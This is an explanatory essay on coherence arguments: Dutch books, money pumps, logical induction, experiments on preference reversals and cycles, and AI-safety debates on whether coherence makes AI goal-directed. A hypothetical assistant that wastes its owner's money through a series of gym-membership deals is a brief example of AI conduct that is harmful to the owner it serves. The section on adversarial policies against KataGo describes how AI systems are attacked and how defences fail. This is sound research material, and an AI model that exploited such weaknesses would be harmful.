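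*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) explains that if no single bet has a stake above $1, this distance equals, in dollars, the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee. A bookmaker can be sure of taking 30 cents from the person with the coin. If that person lowers their credence in tails to 60%, the distance falls to 0.2 and the guaranteed loss to 20 cents. They can continue in small steps, each of which reduces the guaranteed loss further. The agent with four options had no such assurance, since after its first two repairs it could still lose $3 in a lap.

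But a change of belief can itself cost money, even if the beliefs are coherent before and after it. In an example adapted from De Bona and Staffel, someone is 80% confident that a train will run tomorrow and 40% confident that it will run on time. If they learn that it is running, conditionalization requires them to become 0.4/0.8 = 50% confident that it is on time, but they plan to stay at 40%.

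A bookmaker who knows this sells them two tickets today. The first costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the train runs on time. The second costs 8 cents and pays 40 cents if no train runs. Both prices are fair by the buyer's own credences. If no train runs, the second ticket pays 40 cents, and the buyer has lost 8 of the 48 cents they spent. If the train runs, the bookmaker buys back the first ticket for 40 cents, which is what the buyer will then think it is worth, and the buyer has again lost 8 cents.

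A dealer can exploit a change of preference in the same way. Suppose an agent has B, prefers A today, and will reverse that preference tomorrow as part of a repair. The dealer charges it $1 to swap B for A today and another $1 to swap back tomorrow. The agent's preferences contain no cycle on either day, but it ends up with B and $2 less. It could have avoided this by foreseeing the repair or by making the repair immediately. The dealer must know about the reversal in advance. De Bona and Staffel similarly note that a bookmaker can't set up the bets against someone whose plans for updating are unknown.

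They also ask how someone with incoherent credences should learn from evidence, because conditionalization is defined only for coherent ones. They propose that such a person should plan to update in whatever way least increases the loss a bookmaker could guarantee. For a coherent person, this reduces to conditionalization. They don't offer it as a procedure people could follow, but they point out that people update incoherent credences all the time without the inconsistencies growing out of control.

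In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, the philosopher Boris Babic argues that under ordinary Bayesian updating, luck can decide which of two people is more coherent. In his example, two people (call them Ann and Ben) each spread credence over all the possible biases of a coin. Each person's total should be 1, but Ann's is infinite because she puts so much weight on biases that make tails almost certain, and Ben's is π. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their credence in every bias by the chance that bias gave to the result.

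| | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's total | infinite | 1 | infinite |
| Ben's total | π (about 3.14) | π/2 (about 1.57) | π/2 (about 1.57) |

Ben starts out closer to coherence than Ann. If the coin lands tails, he stays closer, but if it lands heads, Ann becomes perfectly coherent, and so more coherent than Ben, purely by luck.

Babic says that this updating can take an agent from relatively more coherent credences to relatively less coherent ones. The word "relatively" matters because Ben's own total moved closer to 1 whichever way the coin fell, so the example does not show updating making anyone less coherent than before. The reversal also depends on leaving out the last step of ordinary Bayesian updating, which rescales the credences to add up to 1. With that step, Ben would be coherent after either result, and after heads he would be as coherent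 as Ann. Babic leaves it out on purpose because rescaling would remove the incoherence he wants to compare. But without it, even a coherent person who began with equal credence in every bias would have a total of ½ after one toss.

He disputes the claim that a person closer to coherence is more rational. He accepts that getting closer reduces what a bookmaker can win, so his example doesn't count against partial repair as a protection against loss.

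### Beliefs that are never finished

Some agents can never repair all their inconsistencies, because there are infinitely many mathematical statements and a reasoner with limited time can't work out how they are all related. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a way of assigning probabilities to such statements that limits how much an opponent can gain from the remaining inconsistencies.

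Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner as a market that buys and sells $1 tickets at prices equal to its probabilities, as in the Dutch book theorem. The traders are reasonably fast computer programs that choose their trades each day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can set the prices so that no such trader exploits the market.

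Suppose the market prices "the trillionth digit of pi is even" at 50 cents and its negation at 40 cents. A trader can buy both tickets for 90 cents, and one of them must pay $1, so the trader makes 10 cents. A single profit like this does not count as exploitation in this sense, but if the market left a similar gap every day, the trader would make 10 cents a day forever at no risk. So in a market that can't be exploited, any pattern of mistakes that a fast program can detect and profit from must fade quickly enough to keep the program's total winnings finite.

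Each day, the method considers a growing list of traders, caps how much each may lose, and works out how they would trade at every possible set of prices. It then chooses prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

The beliefs are inconsistent at every stage, because on any given day the method has priced only finitely many statements and leaves the rest at zero, including infinitely many that are true by logic alone. The prices become coherent only in the limit.

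An agent can therefore go on repairing its beliefs forever and still lose only a finite amount to each such trader. But the theorem gives no figure for this amount, and the agent could lose a great deal of money before its prices improve. The theorem also offers no protection against a trader with far more computing power. The method is much too slow to use in practice. Like the Dutch book theorem, it puts no limits on preferences.

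### Go programs that kept losing

Programs that play the board game Go offer a parallel, though it concerns skill at a game, not preferences. KataGo, a leading program, plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it and, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), reported that it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The new program won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a threat KataGo didn't detect until too late. It did not play well in general. A human player learned the same method and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

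KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. In one, they repeatedly trained a new attacker and retrained the program against it. In the other, they trained a program from scratch with a different kind of neural network. They then trained fresh attackers against each of the three defended programs.

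| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

The retraining protected the programs against attacks they had already encountered. But most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring of stones, so the programs had learned to counter particular versions of the trick without learning to counter it in general.

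These figures describe programs from 2024, and a lost game of Go is not a money pump, because KataGo's goal was always to win and it lost by misjudging the position. But the programs were repaired in the same way as the agent in the four-option example, by correcting whatever had caused the latest loss. Four options form only six pairs, so an agent that keeps its repairs has to make at most six. A Go board has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, too many for a program to correct its play one position at a time. Whether a repair protects it from the next attack therefore depends on how far the correction carries over to positions it has never met.

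## Do people and animals become consistent when inconsistency costs them?

People who lose money in the laboratory because of an inconsistency usually correct it within a few rounds, and the correction often carries over to new choices. The experiments that show this exploited preference reversals, in which someone chooses one bet over another but sets a higher price on the one they turned down. Preference reversals are related to preference cycles, but these experiments did not lead anyone through a cycle of three options.

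### Preference reversals

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- The "P bet" has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The "$ bet" has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. Many people choose the P bet, which nearly always wins, but put a higher price on the $ bet when they price each one separately. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) suggests that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the odds. If they adjust too little, they will overprice the $ bet more than the P bet, because its longer odds call for a larger adjustment.

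Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, reports that 42.5% of the decisions in one of these experiments showed this pattern and 3.1% showed the opposite. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that subjects with nothing at stake had not thought hard enough, and in 1979 they ran an experiment designed to discredit the finding. The share of P bet choices that conflicted with the subject's own prices was 56% when subjects were paid a flat fee and 70% when they played for real money.

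Real money doesn't always encourage people to answer truthfully, because that depends on how the experimenter uses their answers. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) reanalyzed existing data and found that incentives to tell the truth bring people's choices and stated prices closer together. Stable preferences and random error could explain the results obtained with such incentives.

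Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, show how a trader could exploit a reversal. Suppose a woman chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5. The trader sells her the $ bet for $5, swaps it for the P bet, which she prefers, and buys the P bet from her for $3. She ends up with neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

The example assumes that she would buy a bet at the lowest price for which she would sell it. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so she might refuse to pay $5 for the $ bet. But if she already owned the $ bet, she could still lose by swapping it for the P bet and selling that for $3, even though she had said she wouldn't sell the $ bet for less than $5.

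She may still have no cycle in her preferences. Braga points out that people may evaluate bets differently when choosing between them than when pricing them. Each method could then give a consistent ranking, and she would lose only to a trader who exploited the difference between the two rankings.

### Trading against the subjects

Arkes and colleagues reviewed 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related inconsistencies, and found only four experiments that tested whether these inconsistencies lost people money. In the first, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985), the experimenters used arbitrage against their own subjects, profiting from differences between prices. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made anyone whose choices and prices conflicted go through a series of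 trades that lost them money. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether what people learned would carry over to choices where no trader exploited their mistakes, and Cherry and Shogren followed this up in 2007. The figures below come from Arkes and colleagues' review.

| Experiment | Reversals before arbitrage | Result of arbitrage |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | Already infrequent | No fewer reversals, but each cost 39% less on average |
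| Chu and Chu, at most two arbitrage trades | 39 | 5 |
| Chu and Chu, no limit on trades | 55 | 1, after three trades |
| Cherry and colleagues | 33% of cases | Half that rate after three rounds, under 5% after the ninth |
| Cherry and Shogren | | Only 2 of 54 subjects still showed reversals after three rounds |

Subjects in the first experiment also protected themselves, though it looks like an exception. The trader's profit on a reversal is the gap between the two prices, so subjects who lost 39% less on each reversal had probably narrowed the gap without closing it.

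People unsurprisingly stop giving an answer that has just cost them money. A better test is whether they avoid a similar loss in a new case, which the retrained Go programs often failed to do. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Chu and Chu's subjects also avoided reversals with new pairs of bets, and Cherry and colleagues' subjects avoided them in purely hypothetical choices, including lotteries whose prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. In the 2007 experiment, subjects who lost nothing and only heard about money pumps through made-up examples also improved.

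Cherry and colleagues found that subjects stopped reversing their preferences mainly by lowering the prices they stated, chiefly for the $ bet. If Lichtenstein and Slovic were right about how people set prices, this was the sensible repair, because it corrected the mistaken price and left the choice unchanged. But subjects who lost money after stating a high price may simply have learned to state lower ones. Cherry and Shogren's subjects later also set lower prices on other long-shot lotteries that weren't involved in any reversal. They may have applied the same correction more widely or become more cautious in general, and the experiments don't settle which.

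### Markets without a trader

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these results apply much to everyday life, where they think people rarely meet an open money pump except in a confidence trick. A simple rule, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, probably protects people from such tricks, and they can follow it whatever their preferences.

People learn less from an ordinary market. Suppose a bidder values a mug at $10, bids $14, and gets it for $8 because the auction sets the price by someone else's bid. The bid was too high, but the bidder still got a good deal and has no reason to change. Loomes and colleagues set out to test the hypothesis that people correct only the errors that have left them worse off.

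Cox and Grether had found that reversals became less common over five rounds of an auction in which people sold bets. Loomes and colleagues suspected a cause other than learning. In that kind of auction, the second-lowest asking price becomes the market price, so most sellers have asked for more. If they then move their prices toward it, the price of the $ bet will fall furthest, because people are least sure what that bet is worth. The reversals will then fade even if nobody has noticed an inconsistency. When Loomes and colleagues controlled for this effect, the gap between buying and selling prices still faded with repetition, but the reversals did not.

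Longer experience of real markets may do more to make people consistent. *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality* (List and Millimet, 2005) describes a field experiment with more than 380 people aged 6 to 18. The researchers induced market experience so that they could separate its effects from the traits of people who seek it out, and tested whether participants' choices satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference. An earlier version, *The Market*, reported considerable evidence that markets make people more rational.

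### How common are true cycles?

The best-known evidence of preference cycles in people comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky. In 1969 he used five gambles, ordered so that each had a slightly larger prize than the last and a slightly lower chance of winning. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but may choose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last, which creates a cycle. Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most likely to show cycles. He offered them each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, mixed with other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

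People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time. Some of his subjects had cyclic preferences by this measure.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that the measure can find a cycle where there is none. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two out of three places. She teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so she has a consistent ranking every day. Overall, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her three rankings combine into a cycle, just as the rankings of Condorcet's three voters did.

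They proposed a stricter test. Suppose another adviser picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time. Each preference is missing on 10% of occasions, so both must be present on at least 80%. On those occasions any consistent ranking puts the alumni center above the coffee shop. In general, if P(*x*, *y*) is how often someone chooses *x* over *y*, a person who always has some ranking must satisfy

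P(*x*, *y*) + P(*y*, *z*) − P(*x*, *z*) ≤ 1

The first adviser barely passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit. If the second adviser picks the alumni center over the coffee shop only 70% of the time, she fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though her majority choices form a perfect ranking.

Six of Tversky's eight subjects broke the rule, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each made 818 choices, one of which was picked at random and played for real. Only one student clearly broke the rule, and did so in both sets of cash gambles but not when the prizes were gift certificates. The researchers also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled many people's choices and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce.

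This is good evidence that stable preference cycles are uncommon, but weaker evidence that people have no cycles at all. Someone who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A half the time, and the exact opposite the other half, would have a cycle at every moment but still pass the test, because they would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of cyclic preferences might fit their data, though they think simple rankings explain it better. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) disputes their method, which assumes that people draw a preference at random each time they choose. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (Ranyard and Taylor) reviews six repetitions of Tversky's experiment and finds that many individuals' most frequent choices formed cycles, as would be expected if they compared gambles one feature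 at a time.

Other gambles may produce cycles more readily. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes:

- Lottery 1 pays $2, $4 or $9.
- Lottery 2 pays $1, $6 or $8.
- Lottery 3 pays $3, $5 or $7.

All three lotteries pay $5 on average. But lottery 1 has a 5/9 chance of paying more than lottery 2, lottery 2 has the same chance of paying more than lottery 3, and so does lottery 3 against lottery 1. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes experiments by Butler and Pogrebna on this kind of paradox. They concluded that the cycles they saw came from people's actual preferences and not from noise.

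Some animals also make cyclic choices. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to an earlier study of 12 birds, four failed it. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports a full cycle among three odours in a tiny worm, and rules out that different worms simply had different rankings. The experimenters had to search for doses that produced the cycle, so the result shows that a simple nervous system can have one, not that cycles are common. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017), a monkey that had eaten its fill made several cyclic choices among foods. A hungry monkey has more to gain from choosing well, though it may also feel the differences between foods more strongly.

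### Does incoherence cost people anything outside the laboratory?

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that anyone had become a money pump. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps, Dutch books and transitivity described a person whom others had repeatedly exploited through a cycle of three or more options. They also asked about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. Those who replied named ten studies. In the only one that seemed worth a closer look, the subjects' inconsistent bets were hypothetical.

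Some studies even found that incoherent people did no worse than others. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. The consistency of people's probabilities did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another experiment, with over 800 people, those who violated expected utility theory and changed their preferences over time earned more on average than those who did neither, even after the researchers allowed for attitudes to risk. These results suggest that coherence is a poor guide to which people are doing well, though they don't show that incoherence helps.

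Arkes and colleagues add that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Researchers may have taken the costs for granted, or looked for them, found nothing and not published. The search terms Arkes and colleagues used were also better suited to finding losses from money pumps than other losses. A hospital like Robert's, with two prices for a life, saves fewer lives than it could without any dealer taking its money, and nobody who studied it would need to mention a money pump.

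### The best way to survive a winter

Some animals might do worse if their choices were transitive. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, modelled an animal that has to survive the winter. It can store up to 40 units of energy, uses one in each period, and starves if it reaches zero. In each period it feeds at one of the places available to it, where it either finds two units of food or finds nothing. Arkes and colleagues give these figures:

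| Place | Chance of finding food | Chance that a predator kills it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When the animal has between 15 and 38 units, its best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

C is better than B because it offers more food for the same danger. The other two choices depend on what the animal can do later if it has bad luck. If A and C are available, it can feed safely at A for now and switch to C when its reserves run low. If only A and B are available, it has to start building up reserves earlier, because B restores them slowly.

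Feeding at C protects the animal from starvation far better than feeding at B. If an animal down to 10 units feeds only at B from then on, the standard formula for random walks gives its chance of ever starving as (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 13%. If it feeds only at C, the chance is (0.25/0.75)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Both figures ignore predators and the limit on storage.

Arkes and colleagues take this as a case against transitivity as a universal standard of rationality. It does count against applying the standard to the three places. But the animal consistently aims to survive, and each choice gives it the best chance of doing so. "A, with C to fall back on" and "A, with B to fall back on" are different prospects, and the cycle disappears once we describe them that way.

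Time can have a similar effect. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* describes later work by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston, with the example of a property developer who renovates one house at a time. The developer might prefer house B to house A if those were the only two. But if house C might also come up, A could be the better purchase, because B's longer renovation could mean missing C.

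### From people and animals to artificial agents

The people who stopped reversing their preferences wanted money, saw it disappear within minutes, and could change the prices that had caused the loss. An AI system in the same position would have the same reason to correct itself. But a system whose losses appear only in its owner's accounts, months later, is more like the sellers in Loomes and colleagues' markets, who kept reversing their preferences. The human results are also a poor guide to how quickly a machine would learn. Some of Cherry and Shogren's subjects needed only a made-up example to learn, probably because they already understood money and trade.

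We also can't assume that stable cycles will be rare in AI systems just because they are rare in people. A system built and trained differently may start with different faults.

The winter model applies more directly to machines, because its mathematics doesn't depend on the agent being alive. A delivery robot whose only aim is to keep working might choose between three charging points instead of three feeding places, with a slight risk of theft at two of them. If the probabilities were the same as in the model, the robot should make the same cyclic choices. An engineer who tested the charging points in pairs might conclude that the robot was incoherent and reverse one of its choices, which would make it more likely to run out of power or be stolen.

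## If any behaviour can be described as maximising something, what does coherence predict?

The delivery robot's choices stop looking cyclic once we describe them by its one aim, to keep working. In 2018, the AI-safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any agent's behaviour can be described in a similar way, as maximising the expected value of some utility function, so coherence alone does not rule out any behaviour. He was arguing against the claim that a highly intelligent machine must be coherent and will therefore be dangerous.

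### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose a robot twitches three times, each time left or right, and then stops. It has eight possible histories. If it twitches left, right, right, we can assign a utility of 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven, and the robot has maximised its utility.

The same construction works for any agent. For a policy π and a complete history of the world *h*, let

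U(*h*) = 1 if the agent's every act in *h* is the one that π selects at that point, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever else happens, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can do better. A rock, whose policy is to do nothing, also maximises a function of this kind.

Shah's own version awards a point for each act that fits the policy. One of his readers noticed that an agent might score higher by departing from the policy once, if doing so kept it running longer and let it collect more points. Scoring whole histories avoids this problem.

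The function also fits the customer who paid $3 for three swaps and got the original pizza back. If only the history with those swaps has a utility of 1, the customer got exactly what they wanted. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. An airline that claimed to have money-pumped this traveller would be wrong, because plenty of people want to visit Paris and then go home.

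Safety depends on whether an AI system will be goal-directed, meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. The twitching robot is coherent but not goal-directed, and it is harmless, so coherence alone can't show that an AI system would be dangerous. Shah adds that in a fully predictable world, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would require little more than transitive preferences, and it would be strange if transitivity alone could show that AI will kill us. He doesn't deny that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. In a comment on Grace's post, he describes his argument as limiting the reasons we can give for expecting them.

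### What counts as the same situation?

Richard Ngo, another AI-safety researcher, took up the objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The axioms apply to an agent's preferences between mutually exclusive outcomes at one moment, so nobody can observe most of those preferences. The prediction about AI concerns behaviour observed over a long time, so Ngo argues that it needs its own definition of coherence, and that we have to decide what counts as an outcome.

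If the outcomes are whole histories of the world, Shah's function applies and no behaviour is incoherent. But some behaviour does look incoherent if the outcomes are states of the world, meaning snapshots of everything at one moment. In Ngo's variant of Omohundro's drive round the bay, an agent pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If it could have stayed where it was, no fixed set of values for the three cities explains why it paid for all three legs.

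But values over states leave out some goals that people have. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. Nobody could tell whether this had happened from the state of the world at one moment, because records of earlier readers may be missing or false. A musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing the last note while wrongly believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks almost everyone cares about histories to some extent, since almost everyone sometimes acts out of duty or good character.

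Even if preferences are over states, the traveller never returns to quite the same state, because they are a little older and remember the trip. If those differences count, the traveller chose between different options each time and nothing is inconsistent. In practice we ignore such details, though no axiom specifies which ones to ignore. For example, when someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing it.

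Gustafsson, in his reply to Schick, took this difficulty as a reason to disallow some distinctions between options. Ngo responded to it by giving up on using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

### Grace's reply

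Grace replied in 2021 that Shah had shown only which behaviours coherence allows, while a prediction about AI concerns which behaviours are likely. Something can make a behaviour less likely without ruling it out, as a toll reduces the number of people who cross a bridge even though they could all still cross.

She also distinguishes looking coherent from being coherent. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent has done, but the agent's actual preferences may be different and may conflict with each other. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other are stuck because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the quarrelling couple have a reason to settle their argument, and when they do, their car will probably drive off.

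A single agent can be in a similar position. Grace describes an assistant program that offers to buy its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then gets $1 off by limiting the membership to evenings. The owner now pays $6, a dollar more than at the start, for extra classes they can't attend. An observer could claim that the program wanted this exact series of deals. But if it actually prefers its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, and has weighed these differently from one deal to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

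Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble the old one, with less conflict. An agent that doesn't mind whether a red ball trades for ten blue balls or fifteen is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades. The reformed agent will also waste less. A company that rotates between three chief executives may expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, and it would get further with any one of the three. So an agent that stops undoing its own work will tend to become more goal-directed. It will rarely end up like the twitching robot, because AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out wanting more ordinary things, such as money, points or clicks.

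Grace offers these as plausible hypotheses and does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold before the pressure changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to care, treat the loss as a reason to reform (the step Grace finds puzzling), and be able to change its own preferences. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still choose the certain $1 million in one case and the long shot at $3 million in the other.

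Some odd preferences are consistent, so the pressure to repair inconsistencies doesn't affect them. For example, an agent might always value a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Any pressure to change this would come from the agent's owner, who may object if they have just refused to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday.

Shah largely agreed with Grace once they had worked out where they differed. Grace distinguished agents that weakly have goals, meaning they are driven towards something at least sometimes, from agents that strongly have goals and pursue them consistently and effectively. Her argument explains how an agent might go from weakly having goals to strongly having them. Shah accepted this argument and shared her uncertainty about its strength, but he doubted the step from being intelligent to having any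 goals at all. For example, he questioned whether GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, cared about anything.

### What is it to have a goal?

Ngo thought that Grace's reply missed the main problem. Her reply depends on agents having internal preferences that are more than an observer's interpretation of their behaviour. But in a footnote she explains such preferences in terms of behaviour, suggesting that a preference tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo argued that a better probabilistic case for coherence would not help until someone explains what it means for a real agent to maximise expected utility.

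Ngo compared utility to the health points of a character in a computer game, who dies when they run out. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take enough damage, but it doesn't follow that a person has a number of health points. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that such a number would greatly help doctors decide whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might, but said it would mislead anyone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and tissues. He thinks people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

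Grace's footnote is still useful, because what an agent would do in many circumstances reveals more than what it did once. If we show the gym program the $5 and $6 memberships side by side and it picks the $5 one, it probably didn't want the series of deals for its own sake. Shah's function can fit this choice too, since it covers whole policies, but the function becomes more contrived with every case.

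Several researchers have tried to build a measure on this idea. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* accepts that every policy is optimal for some reward function over states and acts, and considers counting a policy as coherent only if it is optimal for a simple one. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a project that Ngo mentored, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They rate a policy as more goal-directed the more likely the second method is to produce it, relative to the first.

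We can apply this to preference cycles. With three options, picking at random from each pair produces each of the eight possible sets of choices with probability 1/8. If we instead give the options random values and choose the better of each pair, we get each of the six rankings with probability 1/6 and never get a cycle. The ratio of the second probability to the first is (1/6)/(1/8) = 4/3 for a ranking and 0 for a cycle. With ten options, there are 2⁴⁵ sets of choices and only about 3.6 million rankings, so the ratio for a ranking is about 9.7 million. An agent that chose consistently among ten options would be very unlikely to have done so by chance.

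Xu and Rivera trained a program to estimate such ratios in artificial worlds with ten states. Policies looked less goal-directed if they stayed put and more goal-directed if they kept more states within reach. They also fine-tuned copies of Meta's language model Llama 2, scoring some copies on every piece of a text and others on only one. Their program could usually distinguish the two groups from the models' internal activity. This shows that training leaves detectable traces, but not that a model has a goal.

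In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the researcher names a utility function and then measures how well pursuit of it explains the agent's behaviour. A mouse that always avoids the cheese can score as high as one that always finds it, because neither is likely to happen by chance. None of these measures explains what a goal consists of inside an agent, so they don't fully answer Ngo.

### Caring only about the end

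Wentworth and Lorell make coherence informative by restricting what the agent values. In *a simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), the agent values only the final state of a world that changes in steps. At each step, the agent sees the current state and chooses an act that fully determines the next state.

If an agent values every final state equally, any policy is optimal. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies are optimal only in that case, namely those whose choices conflict in a way that connects all the final states.

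Suppose a robot starts at one of three junctions and finishes at one of three depots, A, B or C. Let V(A) be the value of finishing at A, and so on.

| Junction | Depots within reach | The robot goes to | Optimal only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B | A | V(A) ≥ V(B) |
| 2 | B or C | B | V(B) ≥ V(C) |
| 3 | C or A | C | V(C) ≥ V(A) |

Together these conditions give V(A) ≥ V(B) ≥ V(C) ≥ V(A), which is possible only if all three values are equal. If the robot went from junction 3 to A instead, values of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C would explain all its choices.

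The theorem also covers choices made further from the end. The value of being in state *s* at time *t* is the value of the best state the agent can reach next:

V(*s*, *t*) = max V(*s*′, *t* + 1)

where the maximum is over every state *s*′ that the agent can reach from *s* in one step. Suppose the robot now goes to A from junction 3, and that it begins each trip at an east gate or a west gate, both of which lead to junctions 1 and 2. Junction 1 is worth V(A) to it and junction 2 is worth V(B). If it takes junction 1 from the east gate and junction 2 from the west gate, V(A) must equal V(B). Values of 1, 1 and 0 still fit, so the robot may have the goal of avoiding C.

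Wentworth notes in a companion post, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, that the equation stays the same whatever the final values are. We can therefore check an agent's values for consistency without knowing its goal.

The proof involves no dealer, trades or money, so it holds whether or not anyone would try to exploit the robot. The proof also extends to approximately optimal policies, where an inconsistency implies that two values are close rather than equal. But it fails if the agent is uncertain which state it is in, as real agents usually are.

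It also predicts nothing if we relax the restriction on values. If we add a large enough reward for each turn the robot takes at a junction, its cyclic policy becomes optimal again. The same happens if each final state includes a record of the junction the robot came from. There are then six final states, and we can build a small version of Shah's function by giving a value of 1 to "A from 1", "B from 2" and "C from 3", and 0 to the rest.

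Byrnes pointed out in the discussion of *a simple toy coherence theorem* that the theorem is also empty if the agent always starts in the same state and no two routes ever meet. Two physical routes may never lead to exactly the same state, but he considers this a technicality because they can lead to states that no one could tell apart by measurement. Even an agent that wants a record of past events to have certain contents in 2050 could do whatever it liked for 25 years and then falsify the record. This argument answers Ngo's example of the sunburnt traveller only if the traveller doesn't care about the sunburn.

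Other restrictions can work too. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) models a goal as a reward for each state, added up over time, and notes that researchers still debate how general this model is. When each depot's reward is fixed and the robot can move freely between depots, a policy of staying wherever it starts is optimal only if all the depots give the same reward.

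A policy can fail Wentworth and Lorell's test without losing anything. Suppose the owner with a preferential gap is offered the egg or the album and takes the album. On another occasion, the owner is offered the album or the egg less $1 and takes the egg less $1. For both choices to be optimal, the egg less $1 must be worth at least as much as the album, and the album at least as much as the egg. Both can't be true if the dollar is worth anything. Yet the owner never turned down an option they preferred to the one they took.

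### What the restriction assumes about an AI's aims

One reader objected that Wentworth and Lorell assume most of what they need to prove, because coherence theorems usually start from preferences and have to derive the utilities. Wentworth replied that he starts from agents that steer parts of the world far from themselves, for instance by making and carrying out long-term plans. A utility function that fits a rock's behaviour mostly rewards immediate events near the rock. He argues that to have much control over the distant future, an agent must behave roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over distant states.

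This makes the prediction conditional. If an AI system cares about final outcomes and is good at achieving the ones it wants, its choices along the way will fit some ranking of those outcomes. The theorem gives no reason to think that an AI system will have such aims, and the same reader asked why we should expect a superintelligence to have them. Wentworth thinks it is easy to argue that developers will train systems to use resources efficiently, but the reader replied that a system can have sensible preferences about resources without trying to get as many as possible.

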